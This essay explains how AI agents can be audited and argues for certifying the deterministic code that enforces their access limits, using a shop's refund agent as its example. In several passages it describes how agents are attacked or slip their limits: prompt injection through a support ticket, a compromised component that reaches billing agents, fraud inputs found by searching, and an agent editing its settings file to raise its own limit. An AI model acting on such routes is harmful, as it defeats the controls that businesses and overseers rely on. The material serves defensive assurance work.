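# Certifying an AI Agent's Access Boundary Instead of Its Individual Decisions

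## What an AI agent does and what an audit certifies

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A program that looks up an order, decides on a refund and pays it is an agent, but one that only drafts a reply for a clerk to send is not. Businesses already expect independent assurance, usually from an audit, about the payroll processors and cloud hosts they use, and they have begun to want it for agents too. Agents are awkward to audit because they are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different outputs or actions on different runs.

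### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. At each step it works only from its context, which contains the operator's instructions, the user's message, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. A tool is a function that a programmer has written and described to the model by name, purpose and arguments. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run that function with specific arguments.

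*How tool use works*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The application's code extracts the arguments from the tool call, runs the operation, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or until something else, such as a length limit, stops it. The model receives only the tool's description and output, never its code.

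An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can read orders and issue refunds of up to $100 on its own, with staff approval required for larger amounts. Suppose a customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked. The shop's software adds the message to the model's context and calls the model, which outputs a request to read the order. The software queries the database and returns the record to the model. The model then outputs a second request, "issue refund", with the order number and the amount. Ordinary code checks the amount against the $100 limit, issues the refund and returns a confirmation, and the model writes a reply to the customer. The same code would have held a refund request for a $240 coffee machine until a staff member approved or rejected it.

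The model, not the shop's code, judged whether the kettle was cracked and whether a cracked kettle earns a full refund or only half. On another run, the same message might have led the model to ask for a photograph first. A line of code compared 64 with 100, and that comparison gives the same result every time.

The shop could instead have put the limit in the model's written instructions, as a sentence telling it not to refund more than $100. The limit would then be text in the model's context, and whether it held would depend on what the model produced. Someone watching a demonstration could not tell the two set-ups apart, so an assessor has to find out which one the shop built.

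The company that deploys an agent does not always run the code that carries out the agent's tool calls. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. A single request from the deploying company's application can then trigger several searches before a response comes back. Ordinary software still executes each search, but the deploying company cannot insert its own check between one search and the next.

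### Controls, and how auditors judge them

In auditing, a control is a procedure or mechanism meant to prevent or detect a particular failure. Examples include requiring a second signature on large payments and routinely removing departing employees' logins. In the shop, staff approval for refunds above $100 is a control against large mistaken or fraudulent ones.

Auditors judge the design of a control separately from its operation. The American standard on reporting weaknesses in financial controls, reproduced in O'Reilly's *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit*, covers two kinds of design deficiency: a necessary control is missing, or a control exists but would miss its objective even if it operated as designed. The shop's limit may have the second deficiency. If the code checks each refund separately, the agent could pay back a $270 order in three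 refunds of $90. The check would operate as designed each time, but no person would see the $270 total.

A well-designed control can also fail in operation. The shop might have a sound check that adds up all refunds on an order, but an engineer might have switched it off for two weeks in March while fixing something else. Operating effectiveness is an auditor's finding that a control worked as designed throughout a period, and those two weeks would count against it.

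The same distinction separates the two types of SOC 2 report, which large companies now routinely expect from their software suppliers. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations that certified public accountants carry out under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A SOC 2 examination looks at controls over one or more of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report describes those controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months according to Wolters Kluwer (2022). According to *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, a Type 1 report gives assurance only about the design and implementation of controls, and a Type 2 report adds their operating effectiveness.

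The testing behind a Type 2 report is fairly mundane. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the auditor samples employees who left during the period and confirms that someone revoked each one's access and recorded it in the ticketing system. For the shop, an auditor would probably sample refunds above $100 and check that each has an approval attached.

AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists three parts of the report the customer receives. In the first, the company describes its system. In the second, its management asserts in writing that the description is accurate, that the controls suit their purpose and that they operated effectively throughout the period. In the third, the auditor gives an opinion on each of those assertions and lists the tests performed, with their results. The opinion concerns "reasonable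 assurance" that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements, so the company is judged partly against its own promises. Only readers who already know something about the system and its risks may use the report.

### Attestation and certification

Suppliers often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", a phrase that Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, rejects in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. SOC 2 is an attestation, in which a licensed accountant examines the company's assertions and signs an opinion on them, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. Pawlicki objects that "certified" implies every company has done the same thing, when one company's engagement may cover only security and another's all five SOC 2 categories, and the businesses may be simple or complicated.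 SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance" either, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. A reader has to check the report to see which controls the accountant tested.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its use of AI. An organisation that meets the standard can receive a certificate, which ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate certification bodies, which accreditation bodies vouch for. In February 2026, for instance, the American accreditation board ANAB accredited the certifier DQS (2026) to issue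 certificates against ISO/IEC 42001.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs how certifiers do this. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces that standard's clauses and those of the general standard for certifiers. The certifier conducts a first audit in two stages, returns for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years and recertifies in the third. It must determine whether the management system is effective, whether the client has identified the necessary controls based on its own risk assessment, and whether the client has achieved its objectives. According to a note, this is not a legal compliance audit.

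The certificate must also state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. Even with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the shop would therefore have no right to present its refund agent as certified.

The terms "certification" and "attestation" overlap. The certifier DNV calls certification "an attestation by a third-party" in *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification*. The difference that matters to a buyer is in the document they receive. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate records that a management system met a published standard, while a SOC 2 report contains an opinion on one described system, with the tests attached.

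### Who draws the scope

In both schemes, the company under audit makes the first decision about what the audit covers. In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser traces this practice to SAS 70, a 1992 standard for reporting on suppliers whose work could affect their customers' financial statements. Under SAS 70, the supplier chose which controls to include, and the auditor examined only those. SOC 2 introduced prescribed criteria and required management to sign for its claims, but the supplier still chooses the auditor and decides which systems the report covers. Zeltser sees an incentive to leave out the weakest processes and schedule the examination period to avoid times of known problems. He relies on his own experience and other security chiefs' complaints, without a count of cases, but the incentive follows from the rules.

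A second way to narrow the scope is to leave out suppliers' controls. When a company relies on another firm's services, the AICPA lets its management either include that firm's controls in the description or carve them out. A shop that rents its language model from a developer could carve out the developer's controls.

The client defines the scope, but the ISO/IEC 42006 clauses that NABCB reproduces require the certifier to ensure that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The certifier must also ensure that the client's risk assessment deals with connections to services partly outside the scope, such as shared databases or an outsourced business function. The shop would therefore have trouble certifying its AI management system while leaving the refund agent out, though what counts as "significant" is open to some argument.

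AIUC-1, a newer certification scheme written specifically for AI agents, has the same problem. Zeltser points out that the scheme contains no definition of an AI agent, which leaves each vendor free to classify its own products and pick one for certification. The vendor also has a similar say in which tools and data are in scope.

Auditors call the limit of what they examine the "system boundary", which is easy to confuse with an agent's access boundary. The access boundary is all the data, systems and operations that software outside the model allows the agent to reach. If the shop's auditor examined only the order database, the refund agent's ability to pay out money would be inside its access boundary but outside the system boundary. The report could then be entirely accurate and still not help anyone worried about refunds.

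### Three things an assessor might vouch for

An assessor could vouch for the organisation's processes by confirming that the shop considered the risks before it launched the agent, put a named person in charge, trained the staff who approve large refunds and reviews its incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover these processes, but a shop can do all of this well and still have an agent that refunds the wrong customer. The certificates belong to management-system certification, which the International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification* distinguishes from the certification of products and of people.

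An assessor could vouch for the agent's decisions, both that it was right to refund the kettle and that it will handle the next cracked kettle properly. This requires a standard for what counts as a right decision, and evidence about future runs, which may differ from the runs the assessor saw.

An assessor could instead vouch for the agent's access. In the shop, that means which functions the agent can call, on whose orders, and up to what amount, and which code blocks everything else. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* states that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

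They also give a scenario that shows the risk of inferring an agent's access from its list of tools. A company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier and gives it broad access at start-up without a proper review. An attacker compromises that component and finds that the ticket agent still relies on old authorisation decisions. The attacker uses the agent to call sensitive account functions, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, even though the ticket agent has no refund tool.

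An AI agent may act differently tomorrow on the same input it received today, so an independent assessor has to decide what to certify. One option is to certify only the access boundary, which ordinary deterministic software enforces, and leave the agent's individual decisions uncertified. Another is to assure the decisions as well. The third is for people to write down the sequence of steps in advance, so that the model no longer chooses it.

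## Why audits built on repeatable controls strain

A Type 2 report may cover twelve months, but the auditor tests each control on only a sample of transactions and has to assume that it worked the same way in the rest. The buyer who reads the report usually cares about next year, and has to assume that the control will keep working that way. The grounds for these assumptions differ between software and people.

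### Testing code once and sampling people

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing those companies' financial controls, lets auditors "benchmark" a fully automated control because human failure generally can't break it. The auditor tests the control once and treats the result as a baseline. In later years, the auditor verifies that nobody has changed the control and retests the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations. If those hold up, the auditor may conclude, without repeating the original test, that the control still works.

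The shop's $100 check suits this method well. An auditor could test refunds of $99, $100 and $101 once, and in later years mostly review the record of changes to the code. The data a program reads also matters, as in the PCAOB's example of an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. If the shop keeps its limit in a settings file, someone could raise it to $1,000 without changing the code, so the auditor has to check that file too.

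International auditors follow similar logic under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 330*, which took effect for periods starting in December 2009 or later. An auditor can expect an automated control to function consistently unless someone changes the program or its permanent data. Even so, the auditor must retest an unchanged control at least once in every third audit, and in the current period if the control addresses a significant risk.

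Auditors can't make the same assumption about people. According to an older text of the international standard on risk assessment, reproduced by Chartered Accountants Ireland, people can bypass, ignore or override manual controls, and they make simple mistakes. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* tells auditors who rely on manual controls to test how consistently staff apply them. Under AS 2201, the auditor must also determine whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do so properly. A control can still be effective despite a few lapses, because the goal is reasonable assurance, not perfection. ISA 330 lists staff changes, seasonal peaks and human error as ordinary causes of lapses, and the auditor compares the rate found with the rate expected.

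Under either standard, an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts still has to test the controls directly, because the absence of errors is not evidence that the controls worked. Similarly, a shop that has had no complaints about its refund agent would still need to test the controls on that agent.

### Which kind of control is an agent?

The refund agent looks like an automated control because it runs on a computer, but when it judges whether a cracked kettle earns a refund, it does a job that a clerk used to do. The Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2021) says that computers consistently apply "predefined business rules", and nobody has predefined a rule for cracked kettles. Under AS 2201, the auditor also considers how far a control can be matched to a defined program. The shop can show the auditor the line of code that compares 64 with 100,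 but no line of code decides whether the kettle earns a refund.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that checking an agent's behaviour before deployment is impossible because "there is no single behavior to verify". The same agent may take a few steps on one run and many on another, and may call different tools in a different order. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and lists Kaptein and Khan as affiliated with a company called Kyvvu. Its point follows from how agents work, but rules out only verification that expects one fixed behaviour. An auditor could still estimate how often an agent goes wrong.

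Sampling an agent's work, as an auditor would sample a clerk's, seems a better fit because it tolerates some variation, but a sample from March supports a conclusion about September only if the agent is much the same in both months. A company can replace the model behind an agent overnight without changing the agent's name, tools or place in the process.

Auditors may soon rely more on tests of controls. ISA 330 currently requires them to examine every material class of transactions directly, however effective the controls appear. IAASB (2026) opened a consultation in August 2026 on revising that standard and two others. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the revision would drop the blanket requirement and allow tests of controls alone in narrow cases, where the risk is not significant and the controls reduce it to an acceptably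 low level. The summary of changes to ISA 330 contains no separate category for software that behaves differently from run to run, so auditors would have to fit agents into the existing categories.

### Where the variation comes from

Four things can make an agent act differently, and they call for different remedies.

**Random sampling.** A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, after the kettle complaint, the model gives 90% to the token that begins a refund call and 10% to one that begins a request for a photograph. About one customer in ten would then have to send a photograph, even though nothing in their cases set them apart. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice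 is, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token.

**Numerical effects.** Even at temperature zero, outputs vary in practice. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a total. For example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but one that subtracts 10²⁰ from itself and then adds 0.1 gets 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and batch size can alter the order in which the chip adds numbers. The shop's request may therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks.

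*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, measured the effect. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The responses included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

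The researchers then rewrote the numerical routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of their two repeatable versions. They had done little to optimise it, so the slowdown could probably be reduced.

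The experiment shows that setting the temperature to zero is not enough to make a model repeatable. In an agent, each output goes into the context for later steps, where an early difference can grow. But the experiment tested one prompt on one model and counted differences in wording, so it doesn't show how often an agent would take a different action. The first split didn't change the facts, because Queens is part of New York City.

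The model's output depends on everything in its context, including details that a person would ignore. One customer may write that a kettle "arrived cracked" and another that it "has a crack, and it was a birthday present", or the agent may have read a longer order history in one case than in the other. Any of these differences can change how likely the agent is to make a given decision.

Ordinary code can also fail on unfamiliar input. The PCAOB describes a control that stops working when negative amounts appear in a file, because its designer assumed that all amounts would be positive. An auditor could find that assumption by reading the code, but could not read a language model in the same way to learn in advance which phrases matter.

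An opinion article in Gulf News describes an agent that reviews purchasing requests and recommends exceptions for a person to approve. After the audit, the company connects it to new data, gives it another tool or lets it approve some exceptions itself. The provider may also update the underlying model without triggering any alert at the company. The earlier test is then a poor guide to how the agent behaves now, even though it remains an accurate record of the system that was tested.

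The article cites a survey of more than 800 governance and IT leaders, of whom only 34% said their organisation keeps a formal inventory of its AI models. The author's firm commissioned the survey, so the figure deserves some caution. But a company without an inventory would struggle to tell an auditor what had changed. AUASB's *Impact of AI on Auditors* advises reviewing any change in an AI tool's data, assumptions or logic, which is difficult when the change happens inside a supplier's service.

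### What exact repeatability would fix

Guy Pearce, a governance consultant, argues in TechTarget's *Reproducibility* that businesses can't properly audit automation whose results they can't reproduce, and advises keeping it out of critical operations for now. He is right that auditors lose useful evidence. Of the four kinds of test that AS 2201 ranks, performing the control again ordinarily produces the most evidence, followed by inspecting documents, observation and asking staff. If the auditor repeats the kettle case and the agent asks for a photograph instead of paying, the auditor can't tell whether the control failed in March or the model sampled a different token this time.

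If the shop had removed the random sampling, used the repeatable routines, saved the full context and kept the same model, an auditor could replay any refund from March and get the same action. That would help in investigating a disputed case.

Replaying a saved case exactly would reveal little about how the system will treat the next customer, who will use different words. A table of answers filled in by coin toss is perfectly repeatable, but checking one entry gives no information about the next. A language model is far more regular than that, but an assessor has to measure that regularity because repeatability doesn't guarantee it. Exact repeatability also wouldn't stop a provider from changing the model, though it would make the change easier to detect, since a different result on a saved case would prove that something in the system had changed.

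Repeatability removes variation caused by sampling and arithmetic, but not by context or changes to the system. Beyond repeatability, Pearce recommends simple, unambiguous prompts, retesting whenever the model changes, and human review of a sample of the outputs.

### What a clean sample can establish

Suppose an auditor tests *n* refund decisions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

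*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the failure rate were above the bound, the sample would have had a more than 95% chance of including at least one failure, so the auditor can reasonably rule out a rate that high. For larger samples, the bound is close to 3 divided by the sample size *n*.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
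| 25 | 11.3% | about 113,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 49,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

An agent that passes 25 tests may have a failure rate well below 11%, or even zero, but the tests can't distinguish it from an agent that fails a tenth of the time. One failure in 60 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

Whether a bound is good enough depends on how often the control runs. If the shop's staff must approve 300 large refunds a year, a 5% failure rate means 15 missing approvals, which a manager can follow up on. If the agent handles a million small refunds, even a 0.1% failure rate means 1,000 wrong refunds. With the $100 limit and one payment per decision, they would cost at most $100,000.

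The formula is also valid only if the tested cases come from the same population as the future ones. Running the kettle message 3,000 times would give a tight bound on the failure rate for that message but reveal almost nothing about how the agent handles messages about toasters. An auditor would do better to draw 3,000 different messages from real traffic, though a sample from June may still misrepresent the weeks after Christmas. Someone also has to decide what the right action was in each case.

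### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A random sample of customer messages estimates how often the agent fails on ordinary customers, but an attacker doesn't send ordinary messages. Suppose one message in a million would trick the agent into paying for an order that never existed. A sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss it, and the auditor would report a failure rate below 0.1%. A fraudster who found that message could send it repeatedly, and the failure rate for those requests might be close to 100%.

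The attacker's attempts aren't independent either, because each refusal gives a hint about what to try next. Resending the same message can also work, because the agent's outputs are sampled randomly. If a fraudulent message works only 0.1% of the time, someone who sends it 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The same calculation gives the 0.1% bound from a clean sample, so an agent that only just meets that bound will probably fail against a fraudster who keeps trying.

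Prompt injection, which is placing text in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions, makes this a practical problem. Kaptein and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that retrieves a support ticket containing hidden instructions, follows them and discloses account data. Retrieving tickets and answering account queries are both normal work for such an agent, so a sample of normal work could show nothing wrong.

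Auditors have long faced opponents who adapt. Under AS 2201, they treat controls as more likely to miss fraud than error, and ISA 330 suggests unannounced procedures where fraud is a concern. These measures direct more effort to the risk, but a random sample still isn't evidence about inputs that someone has deliberately searched for. An assessor could hire people to attack the agent, but would learn only how it fared against those people in the time they had.

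### The comparison with human employees

People are non-deterministic too. A clerk may refund a cracked kettle on Monday and refuse to refund one on Friday, and auditors don't expect to reproduce those decisions. AS 2201 acknowledges that internal control depends on human diligence, is subject to lapses in judgment and can fail through collusion. If auditors can give reasonable assurance about a department of clerks, varying behavior alone doesn't seem to make an agent unauditable.

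I think that is too quick as a defence of agents, but it does defeat the claim that variation alone rules out an audit.

The standards contain no measured error rates for people or software, so the comparison has to rest on how the two kinds of work differ.

Volume is only a limited objection to auditing agents this way. A hundred clerks who each handle 10,000 refunds a year also make a million decisions, and at the same failure rate they make the same number of mistakes. High volume also helps the tester, since an agent, unlike a clerk, can work through thousands of trial cases overnight. ISA 330 notes that software can let auditors test a whole population of transactions instead of a sample. However, a small sample that may be adequate for 300 approvals a year is far too small for a million refunds.

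A daily review that catches a clerk's misunderstanding in time may come too late for an agent, because the agent can make many more mistakes before it. A clerk who handles 40 refunds a day can make at most 40 mistakes before a manager's daily review. An agent that handles a million refunds a year handles about 2,700 a day, and a fraudster who floods it with requests could push that much higher.

The more serious difference is that an agent's errors are correlated. If one of the hundred clerks misreads the warranty rule, the mistake affects at most 10,000 refunds a year, and a colleague may well spot it, whereas the same mistake by the agent's model can affect every refund to which the rule applies. People can share errors too, for instance after bad training, and a correction to the agent reaches every case at once. Ordinary software repeats its errors more consistently than an agent does,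 so a single test can expose them. An agent's errors can occur throughout the operation but irregularly enough that a small test misses them.

Accountability is harder to replace. An auditor can ask a clerk why a refund went through, compare the answer with the documents, and check the clerk's training and authority. The clerk also has a job to lose, which an agent doesn't. If the auditor asks the agent for a reason, its answer is newly generated text that may not describe what produced the refund. Clerks give self-serving explanations too, and under AS 2201 inquiry alone isn't enough evidence to conclude that a control is effective. The shop can make a manager answerable for the agent, but that manager didn't make the decision and may not be able to explain it.

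Shops review a sample of their clerks' decisions, but they also cap what a clerk can refund and require a second signature above the cap. If software enforces the cap, an auditor can test it once and then check that nobody has changed it, whether the refund request comes from a clerk or an AI agent.

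## The case for certifying the access boundary

Certifying an access boundary applies the reasoning behind the shop's $100 cap to everything the agent can reach. An assessor may be able to establish which requests the surrounding software will carry out, even if they can't predict which ones the language model will make.

### A claim about every output

Suppose every tool call has to pass through one piece of ordinary code, the enforcement point. When the model proposes an action *a*, this code looks up the relevant records *s* and evaluates a yes-or-no check *P*(*a*, *s*). It runs the action if the answer is yes and refuses otherwise. Therefore:

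For every possible model output, if action *a* runs, then *P*(*a*, *s*) was true.

The proof is short because the code contains no path that runs an action after a "no". The claim involves no probabilities and assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the model misreads the case or follows a fraudster's injected instructions. The check is a deterministic guardrail, meaning a rule in ordinary code that always returns the same verdict for the same request and recorded state. An assessor can read and test it like any other program.

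For the refund agent, let *R* be the amount already refunded on an order and *x* the new refund. The check could require three things:

1. The order belongs to the signed-in customer.
2. *R* + *x* is no more than the customer paid.
3. *R* + *x* is no more than $100, or a staff member has approved this refund.

The new check allows the $64 refund for the kettle. On a $270 order, it allows a first refund of $90, but a second would bring the total to $180 and needs staff approval. The shop's original check would have allowed that second refund. Under the new check, *R* starts at zero and no unapproved refund can take it past $100, so the limit holds however many requests the agent makes.

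Unlike a sample of tests with no failures, the check rules out unapproved refunds above the limit for every message, including one that a fraudster has deliberately searched for. Even if the agent requests a $5,000 refund every minute, none will be issued without approval.

The evidence also remains valid if the provider replaces the model, because it doesn't depend on the model. An auditor can benchmark the check like any other automated control.

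The same reasoning can be used to estimate the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with its access. If the shop has 500,000 orders open to refunds, the per-order limit alone would let a compromised agent pay out up to $50 million. A daily cap would reduce that, but it has to leave room for legitimate refunds. At a million refunds a year averaging $40, the shop pays out about $110,000 on an ordinary day, so it might set the cap at $150,000. The certificate could then guarantee that the agent can't pay out more than $150,000 in a day without approval. That limit is fairly loose, but a tighter one would start to block customers who are owed money.

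The check does not establish that a customer deserved the refund. Someone whose kettle arrived intact can lie and get $64 back, and the certificate would still be accurate.

### What the claim presupposes

The argument is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Some users could write and run any program, and the Air Force had to assume that one of them might be hostile. Since nobody could vouch for all those programs, Anderson's panel proposed to control what each program could reach. A "reference monitor" would check every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user was authorised to do.

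The panel required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson equates the size requirement with being able to prove the mechanism correct. He writes that if nobody can establish that the mechanism works in all cases, there is "no basis for certifying" the system.

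Anderson didn't think failed attacks could supply that basis. Teams hired to break into a system can reveal flaws, but if they find none, its security remains unknown. He also described a real system that fell short, a Honeywell computer. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that protection suspended, even when acting for a user. If the operating system were counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism would contain 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

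The requirement that the system always invoke the check, also called complete mediation, is easy to violate by accident. An engineer might give the refund agent a database tool for looking up unusual orders, using a login that also permits changes. The agent could then write a refund directly into the payments table, bypassing the check. The shop also has to decide what counts as a refund. Store credit, vouchers and free replacements all cost money, and a check on the "issue refund" function covers none of them. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider makes the same point about a rule against sending messages, which works only if its author has identified every way to send one.

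This requirement also qualifies the claim that the evidence still holds after a change of model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes around restrictions. The evidence still holds if the shop has shown from its design that no other route exists, but if it believes this only because the old model never found one, the new model may find one.

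An agent might tamper with its limit if it can access where the limit is stored. For example, an agent that can run code on the same server as the refund service might be able to edit the settings file and raise its own limit. The shop can prevent this by keeping the check and its settings on a system the agent can't write to.

The refund check fits on a page, but a flaw in the operating system it runs on, the database it reads or the payment service it calls could defeat it. Under Anderson's rule, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements, including being small enough to verify. Few shops could prove their whole payment system correct, so in practice an assessor verifies the refund rule itself and relies on weaker evidence for the software underneath.

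A fourth condition is that the facts the check relies on are true. Anderson left this outside the reference monitor, which assumes that the system has correctly identified every user. The refund check likewise assumes that the signed-in customer is the real customer, so a thief with a stolen password passes the first test on the list.

The agent can also be the source of a false fact. Suppose the shop adds a rule that refunds require a damaged item, and the model fills in a field called "damaged". The code will enforce the rule every time, but it can only confirm that the model wrote "yes". The same problem arises if the model supplies the purchase price or reports that a manager approved the refund. The check should take those facts from the order database and the manager's login, which the agent can't alter.

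The proof also assumed that each payment updates the total, *R*, before the next check. If the agent sends two $90 refunds for the same order at the same moment, the code may read *R* as zero both times and pay $180. To prevent this, the software has to lock the order while it processes each refund.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect enforcement point couldn't enforce some rules a shop might want. Schneider worked out the limits of mechanisms, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. The same limits apply if the mechanism instead notifies the program of the violation and lets it try a different step.

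Such a mechanism can see what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that any rule it can enforce must have three features:

- The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

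Computer scientists call rules with these features safety properties and often summarise them as "nothing bad happens". The refund limit is a safety property because a run breaks it when an unapproved payment takes the refunds on an order past $100, and the code can stop that payment. A rule can also depend on earlier steps. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and the monitor only has to record whether the program has read one.

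A monitor can't enforce the rule "every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one." However long a customer has waited, the refund could still arrive tomorrow, so there is never a point when the monitor can detect a violation and step in. In a similar example from Schneider, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can then stop the seller from doing anything except delivering it, but it can't make the seller deliver.

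A deadline doesn't fully solve this. "Every refund arrives within 14 days" is a safety property, because the fifteenth day without payment is an identifiable bad event. A monitor still can't enforce it, because halting the agent doesn't stop the deadline from passing. The shop would need a separate program, such as one that passes every claim older than ten days to staff.

This limits what a customer can learn from a certificate for the boundary. An agent that refused every refund would never break the $100 rule. Schneider notes that a monitor can always satisfy a safety property by being stricter than necessary, even to the point of permitting nothing.

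Rules about information flow, meaning what someone can infer from a system's behaviour, fail for another reason, which is that the monitor observes only one run. Suppose the shop keeps a fraud score for each customer, which the agent can read but must not reveal. The agent reads a high score and asks the customer for a photograph of the kettle. The request reveals something about the score only if the agent would have behaved differently with a low one, and the monitor cannot observe what it would have done.

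The shop can enforce a stricter rule instead. It could block every message to the customer once the agent has read a score, though that would also stop harmless replies. A simpler solution would be to deny the agent access to the scores. Secrecy would then depend on access again, but the agent would have less information for spotting fraud.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine Schneider's result by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. The shop can prevent a refund because its own code makes the payment, but it can't prevent an individual web search that runs on the model provider's servers.

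Schneider's analysis also helps assessors. When several monitors work together, the system obeys all of their rules. The shop can therefore keep the order limit, the daily cap and the identity check as separate pieces of code, and an assessor can verify each one alone.

### The precedent in aviation

Aircraft engineers had a similar problem with flight software too complex to certify by the usual methods. Certification normally relies on design-time assurance, in which the manufacturer produces evidence during development that each component will work as intended. For an autopilot that uses machine learning, that evidence may be unavailable or far too expensive.

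In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this approach to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. A sophisticated controller flies the aircraft while a simpler, well-verified one stands ready to take over. Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". Simplex became the basis of an industry standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017, after a working group formed to capture a design from NASA's research on autonomous drones. The standards body ASTM International (2021) lists the revised standard, whose worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot, as active.

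The standard calls the uncertified software the complex function. A safety monitor checks either this software or the aircraft's behaviour, and hands control to a recovery function if something goes wrong. The monitor and the recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. In one example from the German Aerospace Center, a cargo drone flies over unpopulated land inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. If it crosses the boundary, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area.

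Much of this also applies to the refund agent. The manufacturer can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the certification, just as the shop can replace its model. The standard also has a version of the fourth condition, which requires data from unverified sources to pass validation and consistency checks before the monitor can use it.

Most businesses would find its coverage rule uncomfortably strict. For every condition in which the complex function operates, the designer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must build it or prohibit operation in that condition. According to ASTM International, a manufacturer can use run-time assurance instead of design-time assurance or alongside it.

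The first half of that rule is hard to apply to the refund agent. An aircraft's safe limits are set on physical quantities that instruments can measure, such as altitude, speed and distance from the ground, but no instrument measures whether a customer deserved a refund. The $100 limit is the amount the shop is prepared to lose without asking anyone, so it allows a wrong refund of $64. An aircraft monitor can also leave a safety margin and intervene as the aircraft approaches a limit. A payment doesn't approach its limit gradually, so the software has to judge it before it happens.

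The second half, a safe fallback, is easier for refunds than for some other business tasks. The shop can hold a doubtful payment until a staff member reviews it, which delays the refund by a day or two. But staff won't keep up if the agent starts producing thousands of doubtful requests a day. For an agent that reorders medicines for a hospital, holding an order could leave a ward without supplies, and letting it through could also be wrong. Neither choice is as safe as a controlled landing usually is.

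The aviation precedent supports the method more than the conclusion. It shows that engineers can bound software they can't certify, provided someone can say where harm begins and what the system should do instead. For a business agent, saying where harm begins often requires the same judgment that the business wanted the model to make.

### Who takes this view now

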